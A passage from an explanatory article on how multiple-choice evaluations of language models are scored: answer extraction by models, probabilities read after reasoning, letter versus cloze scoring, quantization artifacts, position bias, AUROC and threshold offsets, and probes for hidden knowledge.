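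Using a language model to extract the answer reduces these errors, but the extractor can answer the question itself and credit the tested model with knowledge it lacks. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder, one such extractor, replies that didn't settle on any option. With one kind of reply, the larger version of xFinder still recorded a letter in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. Chance would be about 25%, so xFinder was apparently answering the questions itself.

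xFinder also rarely noticed when a reply's reasoning contradicted its final answer. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines, a kind of prehistoric statuette, come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers marked such replies as having no valid answer. When the researchers built 1,000 replies of this kind, the larger xFinder identified only 1.9% of them as invalid. We could reasonably grade the final line anyway, since it is the model's stated answer, but then we learn little from the score about what the model had worked out.

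### Reading the probability after the reasoning

An evaluator who wants both written reasoning and option probabilities can let the model finish reasoning, then read the probabilities of the option letters just before it writes its answer. The most probable letter then nearly always matches the written answer. But its probability means something different from one read before the reasoning, because it depends on the reasoning as well as the question.

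Let *r* stand for a piece of reasoning the model might write. The probability that the model ends up with answer *a* is:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

From one reply, the evaluator sees only *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*) for the reasoning in that reply. Suppose the model's reasoning on the Python question concludes that the answer is B in 60% of attempts and D in 40%, and the model then gives the matching letter 0.99 and the other one 0.01. The evaluator sees 0.99 every time, but the overall probability of B is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The 0.99 doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty because the reasoning varies between attempts, and the letter's probability is measured after the reasoning has reached a conclusion.

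*The Cost of Reasoning*, the study of models that answer questions about images, calls this effect implicit answer conditioning. It tracked the probability of the final answer at each point in the reasoning. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the probability of the model's wrong answer, 3 inches, rose sharply as the reasoning approached it. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the amount of text was not the cause.

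Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models to answer MMLU questions both directly and after reasoning, and recorded the probability of the chosen letter each time. Reasoning raised every model's confidence, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. It also improved accuracy, which partly hides the increased confidence in wrong answers. GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.11, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.11 to 0.28.

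To remove the effect of changed answers, they looked only at questions on which a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on those questions is the same both times, so any change in calibration error must come from the probabilities. The error rose in all seven models, from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B. On these questions, the reasoning raised the models' confidence in their answers without making the answers more likely to be right.

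The probability of the letter a model chooses after reasoning may still carry some information about whether the answer is correct. Fu and colleagues describe a reply in which coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong letter with a probability of 0.94, whereas correct reasoning typically led to a probability above 0.99. This is a single example, and an evaluator would need many questions with known answers to learn whether a gap that small helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

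The option probabilities also depend on how a model reasons. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave one letter nearly all the final probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at greater length. Their final probabilities stayed more spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. The researchers suspect differences in training, but they couldn't test this because the developers haven't published enough about how they trained the models.

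An evaluator can estimate the 60:40 split in the example by having the model answer the question several times and counting the letters. This estimates the whole sum in the formula and needs no access to probabilities, but it is slow and imprecise. In about 90% of tests with ten replies, B would appear between four and eight times. Müller and colleagues compared agreement between repeated answers with three other confidence measures on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, and only agreement was well calibrated.

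Agreement measures how consistently a model reaches an answer, which does not always match how likely the answer is to be right. If a model has wrongly learned that Python puts a space between joined strings, careful reasoning may lead to D in all ten attempts. Neither the count nor the final letter's probability would then show any uncertainty.

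## Do probabilities for letters and for full answers measure the same thing?

Evaluators can score either the letters of the options or their words (cloze scoring), and the choice can make a large difference. According to Gu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 70B scores 93.7% on the harder part of ARC with letter scoring and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

### Choosing the format by the model's strength

OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues propose, scores every model on each test with both letter and cloze scoring and keeps the higher result. The higher result usually comes from cloze scoring for weak models and letter scoring for strong ones. Of the 15 base models they tested on the harder part of ARC, the eight weakest scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze scoring.

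A model can move from one group to the other during training. On MMLU, a 7B version of the open model OLMo stayed at chance with letter scoring for its first 400 billion tokens or so, while its cloze score was already above chance, so letter scores alone would not have shown that it was learning. Letter scoring then overtook cloze scoring, which levelled off.

Treating the two formats as interchangeable can also hide differences between models. On the harder part of ARC, a public leaderboard gave cloze scores of 59.4% for Llama 2 13B and 60.2% for Llama 3 8B, a gap of 0.8 points. Meta's own results, scored by letter, were 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points.

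Ai2, the research institute that developed OLMES, applies the rule to its own base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Its newer set of evaluation tools, *olmo eval*, builds on OLMES.

Keeping the higher of two scores inflates the result slightly. If a model guesses independently under both formats on 1,000 four-option questions, the higher score will average about 25.8% instead of 25%. A more serious drawback is that two models' scores may come from different formats. In the OLMES results for the harder part of ARC, Llama 2 7B has a cloze score of 54.2% and Llama 2 13B has a letter score of 67.3%. Part of that gap may reflect the larger model's ability to use letters.

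### The question matters as well as the model

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters in both formats. These are the average accuracies in per cent, without worked examples:

| | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder part | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 34.4 | 70.8 |
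| PIQA (choosing how to do a practical task) | 60.3 | 78.0 |

Letter scoring did better on exam-style questions, many of which require comparing the options, while cloze scoring did better when the options continued a piece of text, as in pretraining.

A weak ability to connect letters with answers can't explain all of this. The base version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 92.8% on the harder part of ARC with letters, so it could use them. On HellaSwag, it scored 25.2% with letters, which is about chance, and 81.0% with cloze scoring. After ten worked examples, it scored 82.0% with letters and 82.8% with cloze scoring. The model could recognise the right continuation without examples, but apparently needed them to treat the lettered list as a choice.

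Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick the format for each question, which raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 to 7.4 points on three tests of this kind. However, the classifier's input included the position of the correct answer. On PIQA, which has two options per question, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.1% with letter scoring, 76.7% with cloze scoring and 88.4% with the classifier. If the model always chose the same letter, a classifier given the correct answer's position could use letter scoring whenever that letter was correct and cloze scoring otherwise. Accuracy would then be 49.1 + 50.9 × 0.767, or 88.1%. The gain is therefore weak evidence that each question has a format that suits it.

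### One change measured in two ways

Quantization is a common way to reduce the memory a model needs by storing its parameters with fewer bits. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether letter scoring and cloze scoring agree on whether quantization makes a model better or worse. They scored the same questions both ways on eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

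Some of these models answered almost entirely by position. HaluEval pairs a correct answer with a made-up one, so chance is 50%. These are the accuracies of two models at 16 bits, in per cent:

| | Letters, correct answer first | Letters, correct answer second | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 97.5 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.8 | 80.2 | 54.5 |

The correct answer always comes first in the published version of HaluEval, so an evaluator who used that order would have given SmolLM2-135M a nearly perfect score. Across all the models and datasets, reversing the options left the chosen answer unchanged in only 45% of cases. On the easier part of ARC, however, four of the eight models scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring.

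A position preference that changes with quantization can create an apparent effect or reverse a real one, while a preference that stays the same can only hide part of a real effect. Quantizing to 4 bits made five of the eight models choose the first option more often and three less often, by up to 11 points.

SmolLM2-1.7B shows how much the scoring rule can matter. These are four estimates of how 4-bit quantization changed its accuracy on HaluEval:

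| Scoring rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, mean log-probability per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed log-probability | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Letters, correct answer first | −13.6 |
| Letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

Abbas and colleagues then compared the two rules on 64 such changes, covering eight models, two levels of quantization and four sets of questions. The rank correlation between the cloze and letter estimates was 0.10.

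Noise alone would lower this correlation even if both rules measured the same effect. To estimate by how much, the researchers repeatedly split each set of questions in half and compared the changes measured on the two halves. The resulting reliability was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for letter scoring. The highest correlation we can expect between two noisy measures of the same thing is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

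$$\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.84} \approx 0.77$$

The observed correlation of 0.10 is far below that ceiling. By comparison, the mean and summed versions of cloze scoring correlated at 0.60, close to their ceiling of 0.62. Six changes were significant under both letter and cloze scoring. Three of them went in the same direction under both methods, and the other three went in opposite directions.

Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models, with more than one adjustment for length or wording. The recommendation is reasonable, but nobody knows the true effect of quantization on these questions, so the results can't show that cloze scoring is right. The cloze results also depended heavily on the adjustment. Of the ten changes that were significant under the mean per token, only one stayed significant in the same direction under both the sum and the ratio to the option's probability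 without the question.

Programs usually process several questions together in a batch, and how the batches are arranged can also change a model's choices. At 8 bits, rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the models' choices, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. In two of the six models tested, rearranging the batches changed more choices than quantizing from 16 bits to 8 did.

### Calibration losses that came from a preferred answer

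Scoring the words of the options removes any bias toward a letter, but a model can still be biased toward a word. Abbas and colleagues found such a bias when they examined the two largest calibration losses after quantization, both on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions scored by the words themselves.

For SmolLM2-135M, 4-bit quantization raised the expected calibration error by 0.154. Even at 16 bits, the model could barely distinguish the two kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.517. After quantization, its share of "Yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, while the correct share was 62%.

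The researchers tested whether this shift explained the loss. They added a constant to the model's log-odds for "Yes" and chose its value using the other half of the questions. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the questions within each half, so it can't improve the model's ability to tell them apart. With this correction, calibration error fell by 0.031 instead of rising by 0.154. For Llama 3.2 1B, which could distinguish the questions fairly well, it fell by 0.008 instead of rising by 0.037.

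Quantization had no consistent effect on calibration. Of 80 comparisons, 11 had confidence intervals that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements.

### Grouping questions by their correct answer

Two models with the same accuracy can succeed on different questions. Luo and colleagues study such differences with the latent space item response model (LSIRM), which extends the item response theory described earlier. It places models and questions on a two-dimensional map:

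$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here *p<sub>mi</sub>* is the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly, θ<sub>m</sub> is the model's overall ability, and β<sub>i</sub> is how easy the question is. The last term is the distance between the model's place on the map, *z<sub>m</sub>*, and the question's place, *w<sub>i</sub>*. If ability and easiness add up to 2, the chance of a correct answer is 82% at a distance of 0.5 and 27% at a distance of 3.

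Questions end up close together if the same models tend to do well on them. If questions with the answer A cluster on the map, some models must do better than others when the answer is A. Luo and colleagues measure this by looking at each question's ten nearest neighbours:

$$A = \frac{O - N}{1 - N}$$

*O* is the share of neighbours with the same correct answer, and *N* is the share expected if the answers were shuffled. A value of 0 means no grouping beyond chance, and 1 means all neighbours share the same correct answer.

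They tested 18 open-weight models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, using three methods. One scored the options' words without showing letters, another showed letters but still scored the words, and the third scored the letters. They report how much the grouping changed from one method to the next:

| Change of method | 17 models | 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Showing letters but still scoring words | −0.019 | −0.023 |
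| Scoring the letters instead of the words | +0.063 | +0.091 |

Scoring the letters instead of the answer text increased the grouping, but just showing the letters made little difference. With 17 models, the 95% interval for the increase was 0.037 to 0.095. Adding an eighteenth, the very small SmolLM2-360M, raised the estimate by nearly half. Part of the increase may come from option length, because the text scores were plain sums, which penalise long options.

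When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the options in place, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%. The grouping therefore doesn't mean that most models just preferred a particular letter, although a preference for a position could explain some of the 57%.

Rankings from letter scoring and text scoring had a correlation of 0.98 across 17 models. Abbas and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10, but they compared small changes within each model rather than different models. As an invented example, suppose each scoring rule adds its own error, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the two rules will correlate at 225/(225 + 9), or 0.96. If the true effects of a change have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation will be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. The two rules can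 therefore agree about which models are better but disagree about whether quantization helped one of them.

### Two nearly tied models on BIG-Bench Hard

In a separate analysis, Luo and colleagues applied LSIRM to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The grouping was stronger for questions answered "Yes" or "No" (0.96) than for questions answered with a letter (0.37).

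One task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No". The model BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, for an accuracy of 49%. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite, for an accuracy of 51%. Random guessing would give a similar overall accuracy, but with about half of each group right.

To measure the effect of such tendencies on a model's total score, the researchers added a term for each model and each correct answer:

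$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert + \delta_{m,c_i}$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the correct answer to question *i*, so δ can be positive for a model on "Yes" questions and negative on "No" questions. They then ranked the models with and without the average of this term, keeping the other estimates fixed.

| | Correct answers | Rank with answer effects | Rank without them |
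|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Phi-3-mini | 3,253 | 396 | 814 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3,239 | 344 | 97 |

The two models' totals differed by 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. Excluding the answer effects put them 717 places apart in the ranking. These are extreme cases, since the median model moved 61 places.

The new ranking isn't necessarily a better measure of knowledge. Questions with the answer "No" may require different skills from those with the answer "Yes", in which case the extra term would remove real differences in ability. The result also depends on how the researchers define the term. When they estimated it separately for each task, the median movement fell to 22 places. In the study of 17 models, adding a similar term for letters lowered the agreement between letter and text scores from 0.98 to 0.88.

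### What averaging over option orders repairs

An evaluator can reduce position bias more directly by rotating the options of every question, as PriDe does for a sample of them, and averaging the results. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that this cancels the bias exactly if the bias is additive, meaning that each position adds or subtracts a fixed amount of probability:

$$P(\text{option } i \text{ at position } \ell) = p_i + \delta_\ell$$

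Here δ is the effect of the position, and the effects sum to zero. In the earlier two-option PriDe example, the key had a probability of 0.39 at B and 0.78 at A. The average is 0.585, so position A adds 0.195 and position B subtracts the same amount. PriDe, which treats the preference as a multiplier, gave almost the same estimate, 0.60. The additive assumption can't hold for a very confident model, because adding 0.195 to a probability of 0.95 would give more than 1.

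Averaging accuracy can give a different result from averaging probabilities. The model in that example chose A both times, so its average accuracy is 50%, but its average probabilities favour the correct answer. SmolLM2-135M's two HaluEval scores average 49%. That average corrects the false impression that the model is nearly perfect, but it doesn't show whether the model has some knowledge that its preference for the first option hides.

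Gu and colleagues decided that using all the rotations in OLMES was not worth the extra computation. Their benchmarks mostly balance the positions of the correct answers, so a model that always answers B gets a letter score near chance, and OLMES uses its higher cloze score instead. Taking the higher score wouldn't work for HaluEval in its published order, because the inflated letter score would be higher.

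An average can also hide unstable answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions and recorded the models' generated answers. In this table, imbalance is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions of the key, in percentage points:

| | Accuracy | Questions with a changed answer | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
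| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared, but reordering the options changed its answer to more than a fifth of the questions. It got only 15.5% wrong in the original order, so it must have answered at least 7% of the questions correctly in that order and differently in another. Reasoning almost removed Llama's imbalance between positions but hardly affected how many of its answers changed.

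When Abbas and colleagues repeated their comparison and averaged over all the rotations of the options, the correlation between letter-scoring and cloze-scoring estimates rose only from 0.10 to 0.13. Position preference therefore can't fully explain why the two methods disagree. Symbol binding and the wording of the options may also contribute, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

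Abbas and colleagues tested no model above two billion parameters, and they say that they can't tell whether the effects shrink with size. Evidence about position bias in larger models comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They used Zheng and colleagues' test, with every correct MMLU answer at the same letter, and measured the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy. These are the gaps in percentage points, with the models' extended reasoning mode switched off:

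| | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

None of the larger models came close to SmolLM2-135M's 97-point gap, so that result is a poor guide to them. But the bias didn't shrink steadily with size. For example, Qwen3 235B had a larger gap than Qwen3 8B when answering directly. The gap also varied with language: when asked to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

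Li and colleagues scored generated letters, so their results don't show whether larger models get similar scores for letters and for full answers. The results for Mistral Small and Llama 3 70B suggest that the two scores often differ. Cloze scoring often underestimates what strong models know, as it did for Llama 3 70B on ARC. The advice to prefer cloze scoring for SmolLM2 therefore shouldn't be extended to models of that size.

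No one has tested whether the two rules also disagree about the effect of quantization on large models. Even GPT-5.2's position gap of 2 to 4 points in English is larger than many of the differences that developers look for between two versions of a model. An evaluator who finds a one-point change under one scoring rule therefore has reason to check whether it also appears under the other.

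## Can a model know the answer and still choose wrongly?

A model that answers "yes" to every question scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, the same as a model that guesses at random. But the first model may still give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" is correct than when it is wrong, which would show knowledge that its answers don't. To distinguish the two models, an evaluator needs to measure how well their probabilities rank questions whose correct answer is "yes" above the others, regardless of the threshold at which each model answers "yes".

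### Measuring a ranking

Suppose a model judges three true statements and three false ones. For each, the evaluator subtracts the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes" to get a margin (the numbers are invented):

| | Margins |
|---|---|
| True statements | 5.0, 4.2, 3.1 |
| False statements | 3.6, 2.5, 1.9 |

Every margin is above zero, so the model answers "yes" six times and gets three right. But there are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and in eight of them the true statement has the higher margin. The share of pairs ranked correctly, 8/9 or 0.89, is the AUROC, short for the area under the ROC curve. With ties counting as half, the formula is:

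$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of one of the *n*<sub>+</sub> correct cases and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of one of the *n*<sub>−</sub> incorrect ones. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means no separation, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed.

The name comes from a graph called the receiver operating characteristic. The evaluator lowers a threshold from the highest score to the lowest and, at each step, plots the share of true statements scoring above it against the share of false statements scoring above it. In the example, the curve is at two thirds of the full height over the first third of the width and at full height over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 3/9 + 3/9 = 8/9, as before.

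Subtracting 3 from every margin leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but now five of the six answers are correct. AUROC depends only on the ranking, but accuracy also depends on the threshold.

When evaluators use AUROC to test how well a model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, lucky guesses limit the

 score. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* derives this limit. In the earlier example, a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses ten more correctly. The best possible confidence score would rank all 60 known answers above the errors, but it couldn't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The AUROC can therefore be at most (60 + 10 × 0.5)/70, or 0.93. AUROC can also be hard to estimate for very accurate models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) could not estimate it for GPT-6 Sol on one set of exam questions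 because the model made too few errors.

### The same answer 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic questions to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. Each question gave some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions were valid. The rest were valid conclusions with one change of meaning, usually made by adding or removing a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

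The margin between the YES and NO logits nevertheless ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations at one layer and predicts whether the conclusion is valid. The questions came from 30 logical structures, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on structures left out of its training.

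The researchers describe the failure with the threshold offset, the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins:

$$\text{offset} = \frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

An offset of 0 puts the average margin exactly on the line between YES and NO. For Qwen3-0.6B the offset was 4.6, so all 1,200 margins lay far above the line. To correct this, the evaluator records YES only if the margin exceeds a single number τ, instead of zero. When the researchers estimated τ from 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, τ was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well. The median requires no labelled answers, but the evaluator has to know that half of the conclusions are valid.

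Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The researchers compared the margins for 1,120 of the questions with and without the examples:

| | Threshold offset | AUROC of the margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.64 | 0.880 | 50.0% |
| Four examples | 0.01 | 0.893 | 81.9% |

The examples hardly improved the ranking, so nearly all of the 32-point gain came from moving the margins relative to the threshold. An evaluator who saw only the accuracies might have concluded that the model had learned some logic from the examples. Written reasoning did more, raising accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold could achieve with the original margins.

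A threshold that works for one prompt may not work for another. Across 90 combinations of five models with different wordings and answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the researchers applied a threshold from one wording to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the offsets were similar and 63% to 75% if they differed by two standard deviations.

A false conclusion can sound odd by itself, especially if someone has made it by inserting "not", so the probe may not always have needed logic to detect it. When the researchers removed the premises and retrained the probe, it still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone, and the margin could have benefited from the same clue. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped. For those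 conclusions, the probe reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model had computed something about whether the conclusion followed, but less than 0.964 suggests.

### Where the knowledge gets lost

Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
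|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | high | high | a new threshold |
| Knowledge missing from the logits | near 0.5 | high | reading the activations |
| No detectable knowledge | low | equally low | nothing that reads this model |

Qwen3-0.6B was mainly a case of a misplaced threshold. The probe's lead over the margin, about 0.08, suggests that a little knowledge was also missing from the logits. In larger models of the same family, that lead nearly vanished:

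| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy, comparing the YES and NO logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. That loss happened after the model computed its logits, so explaining it doesn't require a probe.

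A maze task shows what the absence of knowledge looks like. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and proposed a final position. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so nothing about the position alone could give it away. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. These are the AUROCs:

| | Probe, position alone | Margin | Probe, whole question |
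|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 moves | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4 to 6 moves | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Accuracy was 50% on both the longer and the shorter paths. On the longer paths, neither the margin nor the probe showed much, and moving the threshold could not have helped. On the shorter paths, the model had computed part of the answer, and more of it was in the activations than in the logits. The result for the longer paths applies only to simple linear probes, since a more complex classifier might have detected something.

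One failure doesn't fit any of the three cases. When the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4B model's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model had ranked almost every invalid conclusion above almost every valid one, which no change of threshold can fix. A model without knowledge would be very unlikely to do that, so a score far below 0.5 is evidence that the model knew the answers but matched them to the wrong letters.

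### Ranking every plausible answer

Logic questions with two answers are a narrow test. Gekhman and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge of facts, and their definition of knowledge as ranking lets an evaluator compare a model's activations with its output on the same scale. For a question *q*, they take every pair of a correct answer *a* and a plausible incorrect answer *ã*, and count how often a scoring method *S* puts the correct one higher:

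$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})]$$

Ω is the set of such pairs. The full definition also averages over all rewordings of the question, but they used one wording per question to save computation. *K* resembles AUROC, except that ties get no credit and every comparison is between answers to the same question. The second difference matters because a model can get a high AUROC over a whole test just by being more confident on easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to a hard one.

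They call knowledge external if the score uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if the score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher *K* than every external score does.

The test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, without answer options. Three instruction-tuned models, with seven to nine billion parameters, each wrote 1,000 sampled answers and one greedy answer to every question. The researchers added the correct answer to the set if it was missing, and another model marked each answer as right or wrong. The three external scores were the probability of the whole answer, the mean probability per token, and P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions.

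One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. These are some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
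| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked all the pairs correctly, so by this definition the model knew the answer perfectly, although it would usually have written "BMW". But the probe scored even the two correct answers below 0.5, so it would have rejected both if used as a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

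On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, which was always P(True). The gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. These are relative differences, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because *K* depends only on ranking. If the gap is real, it belongs to the second of the three cases, knowledge missing from the logits. But training may explain part of it, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions to recognise correct answers from the activations, while P(True) was not trained for the task.

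The models often failed to produce this hidden knowledge even when sampled many times. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. This is unlikely to be luck, since the spouse questions, for example, had more than 200 wrong answers each on average. When the researchers picked the answer with the highest probe score from each model's own samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also added the correct answer to the list, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that.

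### Could the probe be reading the answer's surface?

Villuri and colleagues object that what looks like hidden knowledge in experiments on written answers may be visible in the text itself. They asked models to write a logical conclusion and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. They then trained a separate classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, without access to the model. For a 4B model, with correctness judged strictly by two other models, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a classifier could detect many errors from the form of the text.

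The method of marking answers can also create a false result. When the researchers accepted any answer that contained the right keywords, 15.7% passed, compared with only 5.5% under the strict judges. Keyword marks partly reflect surface features of the text, so a probe can predict the marks by detecting those features, and this will also work on new questions.

Fragments and keyword matching are unlikely to explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. They compared short names of the same kind, such as one company with another, and people checked 1,080 of the marks and found the marking more than 99% accurate. But Villuri and colleagues tested their objection only on their own task, so nobody has ruled out that some visible feature of the names helped the probe. Training a classifier on those names without the model's activations would test this.

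Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a comparison of this kind for a related problem, predicting whether a model's answer is wrong. They gave one classifier everything available outside the network, including the question, the answer, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they added the output of a probe. In the multiple-choice task the models answered cybersecurity questions, and in the open task they had to name the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness. These are the AUROCs:

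| | Output only | Probe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open question | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open question | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |

The probe's AUROC was highest on the open questions, but it added almost nothing there to what the output already showed. On the multiple-choice questions it added 0.03 to 0.04, a real but modest gain. A high AUROC for a probe is therefore weak evidence by itself that the activations contain information the output lacks. This result doesn't directly contradict the 40% gap, since detecting an error is a different task from ranking every possible answer to one question.

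Other evidence is mixed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt, which was within the noise. *Revealing economic facts* (2025), however, reports that linear models trained on the activations of language models with up to 70 billion parameters often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. That comparison is with written text, so the token probabilities might also have yielded the better estimates.

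### Facts that depend on the prompt

Outside evaluators cannot train probes on the leading closed models, but they can test whether a different prompt brings out a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They count it as known if the model also answers four ordinary questions about it, two direct and two reverse. For a passage that says where Oasis played its first gig, a direct question asks for the place and a reverse question asks for the band.

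GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The definitions exaggerate this gap somewhat. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions. If it had an independent 95% chance of success on each task and question, it would count as encoding 99.7% of the facts and knowing 81%, even though the tasks and questions were equally hard.

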